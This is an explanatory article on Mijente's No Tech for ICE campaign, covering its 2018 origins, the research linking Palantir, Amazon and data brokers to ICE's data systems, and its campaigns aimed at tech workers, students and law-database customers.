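# Mijente's No Tech for ICE campaign: its launch in 2018 and its strategy

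## How did the campaign begin, and what set it off?

No Tech for ICE is a campaign to get technology companies to end their work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests, detains and deports people inside the country. Mijente, a national network of Latinx and Chicanx organisers, began it in 2018. Its main targets have been Palantir, which sells software for searching and linking data, and Amazon, whose cloud division rents out computing power and storage. The campaign is still running. In January 2026 Jacinta González, who leads it for Mijente, spoke about it at a public meeting in Tucson, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tech firms’ ICE ties spotlighted by #NoTechForICE campaign*.

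Mijente was founded in 2015 and grew out of #Not1More, a campaign that demanded an end to deportations under President Obama. Marisa Franco, who co-founded Mijente, had directed #Not1More. The New York Review of Books' *Abolish ICE* traces that campaign to the 2010 fight against SB 1070, an Arizona law that in effect permitted racial profiling. Immigrant organisers were told at the time to wait for a reform bill in Congress, but Franco and her colleagues did not expect one. "We knew our safety wouldn't happen through Congress," she said. Mijente's staff were discussing what abolishing ICE might mean before Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

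ICE was founded in 2003 under the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which also oversees US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that polices the border. Many people confused ICE with CBP in 2018. Demonstrators' placards called for the abolition of ICE, but CBP took children from their parents that year, and ICE had almost no part in the separations, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Cubicle Activism*.

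A sanctuary policy is a city or state rule that limits local cooperation with immigration enforcement. For example, a local jail may decline ICE's requests to hold people for its officers. Some of these rules restrict access to data. In the summer of 2018, the mayor of Philadelphia announced that the city would no longer let ICE use its real-time arrest database (Gonzalez, 2018, *Momentum in the Movement to Abolish ICE*). Such a rule binds the city's own officials but does little about private companies that hold similar records. Mijente's account of how the campaign started begins with that gap.

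### Two accounts of the origin

Batista (2025) wrote in *The Fight Against Big Tech’s Impact on Deportations* that Mijente's organisers noticed ICE arresting people in sanctuary cities with information that "seemed to come from the City and county". This should have been rare if the sanctuary rules had worked as intended. The organisers asked how ICE was finding people and came upon technology companies and data brokers, which collect personal records from many sources and sell access to them. In *Palantir is really toxic* (2026), activists from Purge Palantir, a later campaign, gave Constanze Kurz and Timur Vorkul much the same history. That is weak corroboration, since Mijente supports Purge Palantir and both accounts date from seven years or more after the events.

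Stronger evidence comes from an earlier statement in *Who's Behind ICE?* (the 2018 report from here on), a study of ICE's technology suppliers that Mijente and two partner groups published in October 2018. The groups wrote, "We commissioned this report at the onset of the Trump administration." That would mean early 2017, more than a year before the family separations became news.

The rival account treats No Tech for ICE as one of many products of the outcry over family separation. In April 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions confirmed a "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the south-western border illegally, which meant separating prosecuted parents from their children. Gonzalez reported that DHS counted more than 2,300 children separated between 5 May and 9 June; the Migration Policy Institute later put the total at more than 4,000. The news organisation ProPublica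 released a recording of children sobbing in detention, pictures of children in cages spread online, and large demonstrations followed at the end of June. The Migration Policy Institute, which had no part in the campaign, found that the first employee campaigns specifically demanding that companies cut ties with ICE and CBP began in these months.

Each account is partly right. Before zero tolerance, Mijente was already interested in how immigration agencies obtained local data. On 15 February 2018 it posted an article on how Washington State had given an immigration agency information about an undocumented activist. In the preface to their 2018 report, which they published four months after the outcry, the three groups dwell on sanctuary cities and never mention the separations. Organisers who had come to the subject because of the separations would probably have mentioned them.

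Although Mijente was already interested in data, no dated record from before July 2018 appears to show it pressing a technology company to drop a contract. When it began doing so, others had been at it for a month. The separations probably gave Mijente an occasion and a large audience for work it had already started. How far that work had progressed by the spring of 2018 is uncertain, because the only evidence for the commission's early date is the groups' own account.

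### From January 2017 to July 2018

Palantir faced protest over deportations before Mijente's campaign began. In January 2017, shortly before Trump's inauguration, more than 60 people gathered outside the company's headquarters in Palo Alto, California. Jason Prado, an engineer at Facebook, and his friends in the industry had organised the protest, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trump stirs apolitical Silicon Valley*. They wanted Palantir to resist any attempt to build a registry of Muslims, an idea raised during the election, and to keep its technology out of deportations. The company replied with one sentence that ruled out the registry but did not address deportations. The Monitor's coverage does not mention Mijente.

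Workers also acted first in 2018. Microsoft had advertised its work for ICE in a blog post that January. In June, with the separations in the news, more than 100 of its employees signed an open letter demanding that it cut ties with the agency, Common Dreams reported. More than 500 eventually signed. At Salesforce, which sells customer relations software, more than 700 employees petitioned against a contract with CBP. The chief executive, Marc Benioff, rejected the petition around the end of the month, according to *Issue 7* (2018) of the newsletter of the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group for the industry's employees. Amazon workers also wrote to Jeff Bezos, asking him to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement and to take Palantir off Amazon's servers. Workers inside Amazon were therefore already objecting to its business with Palantir months before the 2018 report made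 the link between the two companies a central theme.

There is no sign that Mijente prompted these letters. *On the march against tech company complicity* (Ramirez, 2018) reproduces a statement in which a group of Microsoft workers named the outside organisations they were working with: Science for the People, NWDC Resistance and Color of Change.

Advocacy groups took up the workers' demands within weeks. By 3 July, petitions from ten organisations had drawn nearly 250,000 signatures, according to Fight for the Future's *Nearly 250,000 people call on Microsoft and other tech companies to drop* (2018). The ten included Fight for the Future and the civil rights group Color of Change, but not Mijente. Mijente had joined by 26 July, when a coalition set out to deliver more than 300,000 signatures to Microsoft's campus in Redmond, according to Fight for the Future's *PHOTOS* (2018). In a statement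 for the delivery, Franco argued that if thousands more employees stood with immigrant activists, combined pressure from inside and outside the companies could "bring the deportation machine to a grinding halt".

That month RAICES, a Texas organisation that provides legal services to immigrants and refugees, refused a $250,000 donation from Salesforce for as long as the company kept its CBP contract. Salesforce had said its software played no part in the family separations. RAICES answered that the software still helped the agencies run efficiently, and that "the only right action is to stop".

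Several organisations ran the protests of 31 July, and Mijente led only part of them. Movimiento Cosecha, an immigrant rights group, called a national day of action under the hashtag #WeWontBeComplicit. Ramirez counted protests in ten cities and 28 arrests. In New York, Cosecha and Science for the People, an organisation of scientists and technical workers, led a march past the premises of Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon. Ramirez put the turnout at almost 100, while Science for the People reported hundreds. Police arrested six people outside Amazon's bookshop.

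Mijente's own action that day was in Palo Alto, where dozens of people brought a letter to Palantir's headquarters, according to BuzzFeed News' *Activists Are Asking Palantir’s CEO To Cancel The Company’s Contract With ICE*. They addressed it to the chief executive, Alex Karp, and his employees, and asked the employees to follow the example of workers at Salesforce, Microsoft and Amazon. None of Palantir's staff joined the protest. The protesters read the letter aloud and knocked. When nobody inside would open the door, they taped the letter to it.

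Fourteen groups had signed the letter, with Mijente listed first and the Tech Workers Coalition second. The gathering was evidently a joint effort, though accounts differ on who was in charge. Axios' *Amazon, Palantir play "key" role in immigration enforcement* names Mijente as the sponsor, whereas Vice reports that Tech Workers Coalition activists read the letter. The coalition had also advertised the gathering four days earlier in its *Issue 10* (2018), while keeping the target secret.

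The letter's signers began with that summer's news about children at the border, then connected it to an older complaint. They wrote that family separation was "not a new practice", that officials had been dividing families for years, and that Palantir's software had made them more efficient at it. This also at least partly addressed a weakness in the letter, which concerned contracts with ICE although CBP had held the children.

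Ramirez reported on 6 August that Franco had recently called the relationship forming between the two movements a "tech-immigrant alliance". Ramirez saw the New York march as a further step towards it.

### The name and the launch

No dated launch announcement seems to survive. Mijente's *About*, the campaign's description of itself, gives no starting date, and Batista gives only the year.

The earliest dated use of the name appears to be from 14 July 2018, when the Atlanta chapter of Science for the People and the city's Democratic Socialists picketed a Microsoft shop in a mall. Passers-by joined in a chant of "No Tech for ICE!", according to an article Science for the People wrote after the summer's protests. Mijente's first known use came on 31 July, in a tweet from the Palantir protest, reproduced in Brit + Co's *Ordinary People Are Boycotting These Tech Companies to Protect Immigrants*.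 The tweet included #NoTechForICE alongside #CancelTheContract and #TechWontBuildIt, which the tech workers' movement was already using. Occupy ICE NYC used #NoTechForICE the same day for the protest at Amazon's bookshop. So Mijente may well have adopted a slogan that other groups were using that July and kept it after they stopped. The end of July is the best date for the campaign's first public appearance under its name, though an earlier tweet could change that.

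About a month later, Mijente took a tall wooden cage to Burning Man, the arts festival in the Nevada desert that draws many people from the technology industry. Franco wrote in *We Went to Burning Man to Tell Tech* that visitors got free ice and a fan printed with the question "Who's Behind ICE?" and pictures of Karp and Bezos. Mijente was therefore using the title of the 2018 report as a slogan some weeks before the report was released.

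### Who paid for the 2018 report, and who wrote it

The report came out on 23 October 2018. Press coverage that day, such as *Tech Companies Are Profiting Off ICE Deportations, Report Shows* (Corbett, 2018), described Mijente, the National Immigration Project and the Immigrant Defense Project as having commissioned it from a research firm, Empower LLC. The three groups wrote the same in their preface. But according to the imprint a few pages later, the Ford Foundation, a large private philanthropy, commissioned Empower to do "strategic corporate research" for its programme on gender, racial and ethnic justice. The three groups appear there as users of that research.

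Both descriptions can be true if the groups asked for the study and the foundation paid for it. That is a common arrangement, though neither the preface nor the imprint states this explicitly. The preface and the body of the report are best judged separately, because the groups wrote the preface as campaigners, with demands and a call to abolish ICE, while Empower's researchers wrote the body. According to Axios, the researchers drew on contracting records, congressional testimony and agreements between agencies. Outsiders can check all of these sources.

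According to the imprint, Empower finished its research on 23 August 2018, about three weeks after the Palantir protest, so much of the work must have been done during the petitions and marches. The imprint gives no starting date, and a firm could have produced such a study in the four months after Sessions's announcement or spent a year and a half on it.

Mijente's web post announcing the "new report" is dated 23 October 2019, exactly a year too late. Corbett's article, published the same day as the report, confirms that the year was 2018.

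## Which companies did the campaign's research identify, and what did they supply?

Empower's researchers investigated which companies built and ran the databases that ICE uses to find people. In the 2018 report, they named six as strategically important: Amazon, Palantir, Forensic Logic, Thomson Reuters, IDEMIA and NEC. Forensic Logic sells software that police forces use to share their files. Thomson Reuters is a data broker as well as a news company, and IDEMIA and NEC make systems for matching fingerprints and faces.

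### How the researchers chose the companies

Most of the evidence came from government documents. DHS publishes privacy impact assessments, which describe what a database holds, who may use it and which other systems it connects to. The researchers compared these with federal contracts, spending records and lobbying disclosures. They also used public-records requests, including some to the Mexican government that produced two agreements on sharing data with DHS. Researchers can use this method to find out who got paid and which systems connect, but they can learn much less about what agents did with the systems. The groups seem to have known this, because in their preface they asked for more research into how tools like ICM "work on the ground".

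The researchers chose companies for their "involvement at multiple points in the profiling, tracking and apprehension" of undocumented people. Ranking companies by contract size would have produced a different list. Dev Technology, a Washington-area contractor, held ICE contracts worth up to $119.6 million under a single DHS purchasing scheme, while Palantir's contract to build ICM was worth $53.1 million. Amazon was not a direct contractor for ICM, since a reseller called Four Points Technology held the $22.7 million hosting contract.

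That test is reasonable, because a company that links or hosts many systems can matter more than the value of its contracts suggests. But the researchers applied it loosely. They left Dev Technology off the list of six, although it managed the main database of Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), the ICE division that carries out deportations. The company was also building the link through which DHS shares biometric data with Mexico, and it worked for CBP too. A little-known company would have been a poor target for a campaign aimed at workers, students and customers, though there is no evidence that this influenced the choice.

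### How one person's record could reach ICE

ICE's other main division is Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which investigates smuggling, trafficking and other cross-border crime. HSI and ERO keep their cases in separate systems, which draw on several others.

| System | Main users | What it held | Main contractor in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Police, HSI, ERO and others | Public and commercial records | Thomson Reuters |
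| COPLINK | More than 5,100 law enforcement agencies | Police files | Forensic Logic |
| ICM | HSI | Investigators' case files | Palantir |
| FALCON | HSI | Copies of case files and other data, for analysis | Palantir |
| Enforcement Integrated Database (EID) | ERO | Arrests, detentions and removals | Dev Technology |
| IDENT | All of DHS | Fingerprints, faces and irises | CSRA |

Thomson Reuters sells access to personal records through CLEAR, including electricity accounts, car registrations, property records, court files and arrest records from more than 2,200 facilities. CLEAR also provides sightings from cameras that read number plates, which come from another company, Vigilant Solutions. These records can cover people without legal status who live in sanctuary cities. In 2018 HSI had contracts for CLEAR potentially worth more than $46 million, and ERO paid separately for the number-plate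 data.

When police stop someone and enter their details into COPLINK, the file may include the person's employer, associates and the places where they spend time. COPLINK began in 1997 at the University of Arizona, with federal money and help from border officials in Tucson. ICE's Law Enforcement Information Sharing Service connects ICE to regional police networks, some of which run on COPLINK. In 2018 these networks covered San Diego, Los Angeles, Seattle, Arizona and Texas. An ICE spokesman said in 2017 that the agency had made no new agreements since 2011. ICE therefore could not reach all 5,100 agencies that used COPLINK through these networks, but the service also connected it to an FBI system to which more than 5,300 agencies contributed.

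If an HSI agent opens a case involving her, the agent creates a "subject record" in ICM and links it to other people, vehicles and businesses. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for ICE Investigative Case Management* (2016), ICM then sends the agent's query to other government databases, including ERO's, and the agent can import some of the results into the case file. By default, every other ICM user can see the subject record. Every 24 hours, new and changed records go through a data warehouse to FALCON, where agents look for connections among them. ICE also required CLEAR to connect to FALCON, so that an agent could combine the broker's records with the government's to locate somebody.

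Amazon supplies the servers that the systems run on. When the research ended, ICE was moving all of ICM to Amazon's cloud. Amazon does not collect or search the woman's records, and in principle another cloud company could do the same job. Amazon matters in the research because of how many systems had moved to its cloud or were about to.

Part of the 2018 report describes how the cloud companies gained this position. Vivek Kundra, the federal chief information officer, introduced a "Cloud First" policy in 2010 and later went to work for Salesforce. Mark Schwartz moved the core systems of the DHS agency that handles immigration applications to Amazon's cloud, then joined Amazon in 2017. Amazon, Microsoft and EMC founded a lobbying group alongside a congressional caucus on cloud computing, and their political committees gave the caucus's members more than $250,000. This shows that the companies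 had good access to officials, but not that the access won them any particular contract.

### Could the chain get round a sanctuary policy?

Where data brokers were concerned it clearly could, since sanctuary rules do not bind them.

The groups made a stronger claim about Palantir, writing in their preface that police in sanctuary cities use the same Palantir systems as ICE and so give ICE information every time they log on. The research behind the preface supports a weaker claim. Police and sheriffs in California had spent more than $50 million on Palantir software since 2009, mostly from DHS grants, and much of it went to fusion centres, where local and federal agencies pool intelligence. Jacinta González told Corbett that many of the Californian cities with Palantir contracts were sanctuary cities. But two agencies cannot see each other's files just because they bought the same product.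 Police forces around Los Angeles signed a memorandum before they shared data between their Palantir systems. The researchers showed that many such connections existed but did not trace an arrest through them.

Another route depended much less on these companies. When a local jail takes a prisoner's fingerprints, the FBI and DHS check them against each other's databases under a programme called Secure Communities. This would continue even if a city cancelled its Palantir and COPLINK contracts. The commercial route probably matters most for people who have never been in jail, and for finding the current addresses of those who have.

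### What the figures count

Several numbers in the preface differ from those in the research. The preface's numbers spread further, partly because Chavez (2019) repeated them on Mijente's website in *New Report Exposes Tech & Data Companies Behind ICE*.

The groups wrote that about 10% of DHS's $44 billion budget, or $4.4 billion, went on data management. Empower put the department's 2019 information technology budget at $6.8 billion, or 9.4% of the total, which implies a total of about $72 billion. The $44 billion may come from a narrower definition of the budget. Most of the money in either estimate was unrelated to ICE. The $6.8 billion covers the whole department, including the Coast Guard and the Secret Service, and the three immigration agencies together accounted for 42.6% of it. Only $141.6 million was marked for cloud services. The researchers gave this as 0.2% of the technology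 budget, but it is about 2%. They warned that the true amount was higher, because some systems that used the cloud did not report the cost separately.

IDENT, the department's biometric database, held nearly 230 million identities, mostly fingerprint records. ICE, border officers and the agency that handles immigration applications all add to it, so it includes many ordinary travellers and applicants rather than suspects. The groups described Amazon as the database for these records, but Empower found only that IDENT backed up its data on Amazon's cloud.

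The preface lists 204 federal authorisations for Amazon, 150 for Microsoft, 31 for Salesforce and 27 for Google. An authorisation is a security approval that lets an agency use a cloud service, not a contract, and the counts cover every federal agency. Empower's own table lists 174 for Amazon and 132 for Microsoft, perhaps because the numbers grew between August and October. The federal list of cloud services approved at DHS did not connect Amazon with ICE, but the researchers pointed out that the list was incomplete, since contracts showed ICE moving systems to Amazon.

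The preface and the research also differ on COPLINK. Amazon hosted it according to the preface, but the research lists the host as Nlets, a network owned by the states, and Forensic Logic as only a partner in an Amazon sales programme. The research is more likely to be right, because it cites the company's own announcement. All these discrepancies make Amazon look somewhat more central than the evidence suggests, although the move of ICM to Amazon's cloud is well documented.

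### How directly did the products serve deportation?

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees in June 2018 that ICE used the company's cloud for "legacy mail, calendar, messaging, and document management workloads", Fortune (2018) reported. The company had been less modest in January, when it wrote that it was "proud" of its work for ICE, according to Axios' *Under fire, Microsoft CEO calls child separation policy "abhorrent"* (2018). The January post had also mentioned deep learning and facial recognition. Executives now denied that the $19.4 million contract involved either, according to TechSpot's *CEO Satya Nadella replies to employee demands for Microsoft to end contract*.

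Both statements could be true if the post described what ICE might do with Microsoft's cloud and Nadella described what ICE was doing with it. The federal list of cloud services at DHS fits his account because it includes Microsoft only for its office software, but the list had large gaps.

Salesforce was referring to its CBP contract when it denied any part in the family separations, and Nadella's assurance was also partly about the separations. Neither statement really answered RAICES's objection to Salesforce, that such software still helps the agencies run. Whether that makes a supplier responsible for deportations is a moral question that contract records cannot settle.

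Palantir (2022) gave a more specific defence in a letter to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, writing that it had no contract or other formal relationship with ERO. It said its work was for HSI, which it described as an investigator of transnational crime, and consisted only of ICM and FALCON. The company complained that critics wrote "ICE" when they should have specified a division. Mijente's preface is open to this complaint because it goes straight from Palantir's case management software to deportation. Only Empower's part of the report distinguishes HSI from ERO.

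Palantir was right about who its customer was, and right that ICM was not ERO's main system, but ERO's deportation officers could use its software without a contract of their own. DHS stated in 2016 that ERO officers used ICM to manage immigration cases that they were presenting for criminal prosecution. They managed civil cases, which include ordinary deportations, in EID, but could search ICM for information to support them.

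Two sets of internal ICE documents made public in 2019 give some idea of how agents used ICM and FALCON. Mijente publicised the first in May. It concerned a 2017 operation, officially against human smuggling, in which agents investigated relatives of children who had crossed the border alone. ICE told agents to record this work in ICM. In July the New York radio station WNYC published emails in which an ICE supervisor told agents to use FALCON's mobile app during immigration raids on 7-Eleven shops.

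Palantir did not dispute ICM's role in the 2017 operation. It wrote that any HSI agents who took part "would have been expected to log their activities in the ICM system", and that it could not say how far HSI was involved.

The documents prove that HSI's work extended to immigrant families and workplaces, and that ICE expected its agents to use Palantir's products there, so "criminal investigations" is a misleadingly narrow description of the software's purpose. The documents do not establish how many arrests depended on the software. Agents may have used ICM only to record what they had done, and might have found the same people without it. The emails about FALCON are stronger evidence that arrests depended on the software, because agents use that mobile app in the field during operations. However, the emails show only that agents were told to use the app, not what they found with it.

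### The supply chain in 2025 and 2026

ICM is still in use. 404 Media saw parts of a recent version that lets users filter people by hundreds of categories, according to its article *Inside a Powerful Database ICE Uses to Identify and Deport People*. Biometric Update's *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir for new surveillance backbone* reported that ICE was preparing to order the next version from Palantir without competitive bidding, and described ICM as intertwined with ImmigrationOS, a newer Palantir system. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that opposes these programmes, describes ICM as supporting both criminal cases and civil detention and deportation cases. Another Biometric Update article also mentions deportation records from ERO in ICM, which, if correct, further weakens the distinction Palantir drew in 2022.

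The same article's present-tense description of FALCON is out of date, since ICE announced in 2022 that it would replace the system. By then HSI had been developing its own analysis platform, RAVEn, for at least two years. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Repository for Analytics in a Virtualized Environment* (2020) describes a cloud system in which HSI runs its own tools, some based on machine learning, on data from many sources. One tool picks out names, phone numbers and addresses from agents' written reports and maps how they are related. RAVEn takes in data daily from ICM and from EID, the database in which ERO records arrests and removals. It also receives records of phone calls people make from immigration detention. HSI's platform was already designed to combine its data with ERO's when Palantir told its critics in 2022 that the two had separate information systems. With RAVEn,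 ICE now does itself some of the analysis it used to buy from Palantir.

Large companies' work for ICE remains hard to trace. Fortune (2025) searched federal spending data for Fortune 500 companies with active ICE contracts in mid-June 2025 and found firms that supplied software, hardware and delivery services. Many had won their contracts under President Biden. Such a search misses companies that sell through intermediaries, as Amazon did through Four Points Technology. According to Inverse, Business Insider found at least 26 active contracts through which intermediaries supplied ICE and CBP with products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some were for office software and others for cloud platforms, and the big companies did not always know the details.

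According to a January 2026 Forbes headline listed by the activist site Cross Cultural Solidarity, ICE and CBP's purchases of cloud services from Amazon and Microsoft under Trump reached a record $140 million. That total combines two agencies and two companies, so it doesn't show how much ICE alone bought from Amazon.

The government has also been making it easier for federal agencies to share records, a source of data that plays only a small part in the 2018 report. Trump issued an executive order against "information silos", and the Department of Government Efficiency, his cost-cutting office, has tried to combine agencies' records in a shared repository, according to Brookings. ICE could then get details that people gave another agency for an unrelated purpose, without going through a local police force or a data broker.

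## Why press companies, and what was each group asked to do?

Mijente's organisers explained their strategy piecemeal. The fullest explanations are in the groups' preface to the 2018 report, an interview with Jacinta González from October 2019 and a 2025 article by Cinthya Rodriguez, a national organiser for the campaign. Put together, they amount to an argument in four steps:

1. ICE cannot run its data systems without products and services from technology companies.
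2. Washington was unlikely to restrain ICE while Trump was president.
3. The companies depend on workers, recruits, customers and investors, who can withhold their labour, money or goodwill.
4. If enough of these people do so, a contract with ICE will cost a company more than it is worth. The company will then drop the contract, or at least ICE's work will slow down.

The groups gave their political reason at the end of their preface, which Chavez reproduced. With Trump in office, they wrote, "significant change in Washington, D.C., is unlikely", so they would turn to local politicians and the private sector. Rodriguez (2025), in *Trump's War on Immigrants Wouldn't Be Possible Without Big Tech*, described pressure on the companies' economic interests as "throwing sand in the gears of institutional cruelty". On this view the campaign could do some good by slowing those institutions down, even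 if no company cancelled anything. For instance, Palantir might struggle to hire engineers and deliver its software late. That is a realistic aim, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the campaign had achieved it.

The argument is weakest when applied to a single company, because ICE depends on technology companies in general but may not depend on any one of them. Mijente wrote in its petition *Tell Amazon Stop Storing Information for ICE* that without Amazon, Palantir "would be unable to help ICE", but this overlooks Amazon's rivals. Driving out one supplier helps only if ICE finds it slow or expensive to replace, or if rivals see the trouble it had and stay away.

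### Cities and states

Mijente never stopped making demands of government. González told VICE that changing public policy and confronting companies were "all part of the same fight".

In their preface, the groups first asked states and cities to end predictive policing programmes, contracts with data brokers that work for ICE, and contracts for technology that gives ICE unrestricted access to local data. They wrote that any city or state with a Palantir contract should cancel it immediately, and that states should consider laws that let people decide how others use their biometric scans. They also urged technology workers to keep speaking out and called for more research into Amazon, Palantir and the industry's political donations.

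A city that drops Palantir closes a possible route to its data and reduces the company's revenue, so this demand was economic as well as political. Mijente has continued to make the demand in some form. In 2025 Rodriguez was asking local governments for sanctuary rules without loopholes. In March 2026 a speaker from Mijente was due to join an online workshop, advertised on Action Network, about local campaigns against Palantir's contracts with medical centres and utilities.

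### Workers

Employees have leverage that bad press lacks because they can stop doing the work. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, used a definition from labour economics: a side's bargaining power depends on how much the other side would lose without a deal and how well the first side could bear its own losses. He argued that AI specialists had a lot of this power because companies could not find enough of them. Software also needs constant maintenance, so a company cannot easily wait out a dispute. He added that large technology companies are sensitive to public opinion because they mostly sell to the public. That is true of Amazon but not of Palantir, whose customers are governments and businesses.

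The main precedent was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google had joined it as a subcontractor in September 2017, and the public learned of this in March 2018. By April, 3,000 employees had signed a letter of protest, and by May the number was close to 4,000. That month, Gizmodo (2018) reported the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. About a dozen people left, according to Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018). One of them said they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join the company. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, announced that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following March.

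The contract Google gave up was worth only $9 million. However, its executives had seen the deal as a way to win larger defence contracts, and internal emails showed that they expected it to bring in over $250 million, according to Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). A petition and a few resignations had changed Google's plans in about three months. The groups had Google's workers in mind, among others, when they wrote in their preface that employees were threatening to withhold their labour.

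Palantir was much harder to pressure than Google, which earned most of its money from advertising and could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Palantir, by Rodriguez's account, gets half its revenue from government contracts. The Pentagon also kept Maven going, and some of the work seems to have gone to a company with fewer objections. In 2020 González listed support for Maven among Palantir's activities, according to VICE's *Activists Are Protesting Against Palantir Across the Country This Week*.

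The precedent also did not hold at Google. In spring 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", although nearly 600 employees had signed a letter opposing the deal. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who had resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Abdalla, in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets It!*, found that workers' successes had become rarer across the industry, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts with clauses that prevent them from cancelling under employee pressure.

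At Palantir the organisers had to appeal to staff from outside. In August 2019 protesters blocked its cafeteria, according to Media Alliance's *Protesters Block Palantir’s Cafeteria To Pressure Big Data Company* (2019). On 13 September more than a hundred people protested at its offices in Palo Alto and New York. Karp had just defended the work for ICE in the Washington Post, but the protesters aimed their messages mainly at his employees, according to VICE's *How Workers Are Fighting Back Against Big Tech* (2019). In Palo Alto they put up barbed-wire fencing and chanted that ICE's crimes "depend on you". In Manhattan the organiser Abby Stein said that IBM's technology had helped identify Jews during the Holocaust. She asked how many families would stay together if Palantir's workers refused to continue the work.

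### Recruits

Unlike employees, students did not risk losing a job, and Mijente could reach them without having to get inside a company. González said that technology companies need new people and new ideas to grow. She also accused Palantir of hiring students without making clear what they would help build.

In September 2019 students began signing a pledge. After ten days the organisers announced more than 1,200 signatures from 17 campuses, although #NoTechForICE's *Students Launch Campaign Targeting Palantir* lists 18. The wording varied by campus, but every version included a promise not to work at Palantir while it worked for ICE. One version, on Mijente's *Students Pledge #NoTechForICE*, ends: "They cannot build these tools if we don’t work on them." It also commits students to driving recruiters out of career fairs, protesting against company speakers and pressing universities to drop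 Palantir's sponsorship.

Mijente modeled its campus campaign on the one against Dow Chemical, which made napalm for the Vietnam War. Students in the 1960s tried to stop Dow from recruiting on campus, and its recruiters reportedly packed a lunch because they expected to be locked in a classroom. Mijente chose the universities where Palantir recruited most actively, according to Kesslen and Ingram in *Campus activists find a target at the intersection of immigration and technology*.

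Palantir was paying several of these universities for access to students. The organisers published five annual fees:

| University | Palantir's annual fee |
|---|---|
| Stanford | $24,000 |
| Berkeley | $20,000 |
| Brown | $15,000 |
| Washington | $10,000 |
| Pennsylvania | $2,000 |
| Total | $71,000 |

They could not find out what it paid MIT. The total is tiny compared with the $53.1 million contract for ICM, and none of these universities would have missed the money much. The access Palantir got in return mattered more. It could include information sessions, places at career fairs, contact with faculty and students' résumés. The organisers claimed that the company's growth would stall without such partnerships. That is an exaggeration, since Palantir could still advertise jobs and hire engineers from competitors, but losing easy access to computer science departments would have made recruiting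 somewhat harder.

The protests were often small and direct. At a Duke career fair in September, Cat Jeon stood beside Palantir's table and asked other students whether they knew the company worked with ICE. Some left the queue. On 2 October about 30 people disrupted a Palantir recruiting event at Carnegie Mellon, held 500 conversations with passers-by and collected 150 promises not to work for the company, according to Collective Action in Tech, a database of protests by technology workers. On 19 November students protested at 16 universities in the United States and Britain, including Stanford, Yale, Georgia Tech, Oxford and Cambridge. Kesslen and Ingram credited Mijente with much of the organising.

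Universities mostly replied, as Duke did, that students should choose for themselves. Carnegie Mellon said it supported both the protesters and students who wanted to consider particular employers. Berkeley professors Jeffrey Bokor and John Canny said their programme did not restrict companies because students held diverse views on recruiting.

This is a fair answer to the students who wanted recruiters off campus. It does not address the pledge, which was itself a choice about where to work. It only partly answers the demand to end paid partnerships, because a university can stop selling a company privileged access and still let its students apply for jobs there.

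Berkeley's spokesman, Dan Mogulof, made a different objection, telling Campus Reform that only 200 of the university's 42,000 students (about 0.5%) had signed (*Students at Harvard, Berkeley, etc.: We won’t work for Palantir*). He was right that the signatories did not speak for the student body, but Palantir was not trying to hire all of it, and 200 refusals would matter if most came from computer scientists. The organisers do not seem to have published figures by subject, so it is unclear how many of the signatories Palantir might have wanted to hire.

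The later totals have the same weakness, because a pledge from someone who would never have applied to Palantir doesn't deprive it of a recruit. #NoTechForICE's *Students vs ICE* counted more than 3,000 students at more than 35 campuses, and the pledge page eventually reached 3,788 signatures in 38 local campaigns. Of these, 363 came from MIT and 362 from the University of Puget Sound, a small liberal arts university that is not on the organisers' list of Palantir's partners.

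Two recruiters gave Kesslen and Ingram different views on whether the idea could work. Evan Pollock thought moral doubts could persuade engineers who were already thinking of leaving a company like Palantir to go. Charles Moore said fewer than 10% of candidates ask about an employer's position on social justice or its willingness to accommodate employees' views.

### Customers

Lawyers were already paying two of ICE's suppliers: Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and the British company RELX, which owns LexisNexis. Virtually every American law firm and law school uses these legal databases. On 14 November 2019, Mijente, the Immigrant Defense Project, Law Students Against ICE and Researchers Against Surveillance launched a petition asking both companies to end their contracts with ICE and DHS. About 300 lawyers, students and scholars had signed by then, according to The Intercept's *Lawyers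 and Scholars to LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters* (2019).

In the full letter, #NoTechForICE's *Reuters & RELX*, the organisers valued Thomson Reuters' six ICE contracts at up to $54.4 million and RELX's at $2.2 million. They also asked the companies to stop working with Palantir. Both companies had data partnerships with Palantir, and the organisers feared that ICE could otherwise keep getting the same records through its software.

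Sarah Lamdan, a law professor and librarian at the City University of New York, argued that lawyers' subscriptions were paying for products that ICE used against their clients. She also worried that the companies might share lawyers' searches with the government. Both companies denied passing research data to their other products. Thomson Reuters said its services for ICE supported criminal investigations and cases involving threats to national security or public safety, but did not explain how it could be sure ICE used them for nothing else.

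The signatories warned the companies that they might lose market share, but this was hard to bring about because a law school that gave up Westlaw would normally turn to LexisNexis, whose owner also worked for ICE. In 2021, students from more than 20 law schools formed the End the Contract Coalition and asked their universities to cancel both services, according to Washington Square News' *Law students push for NYU to cut ties with legal databases*. Price's *Law Students Protest Research Database Contracts With ICE* (2021) reproduced a report that law schools were stuck with the databases because their graduates would need them throughout their careers. The University of Washington's librarians took a middle course in *No Easy Answers* (2022), declaring strong opposition to business practices that violate human rights and saying they would advocate for change.

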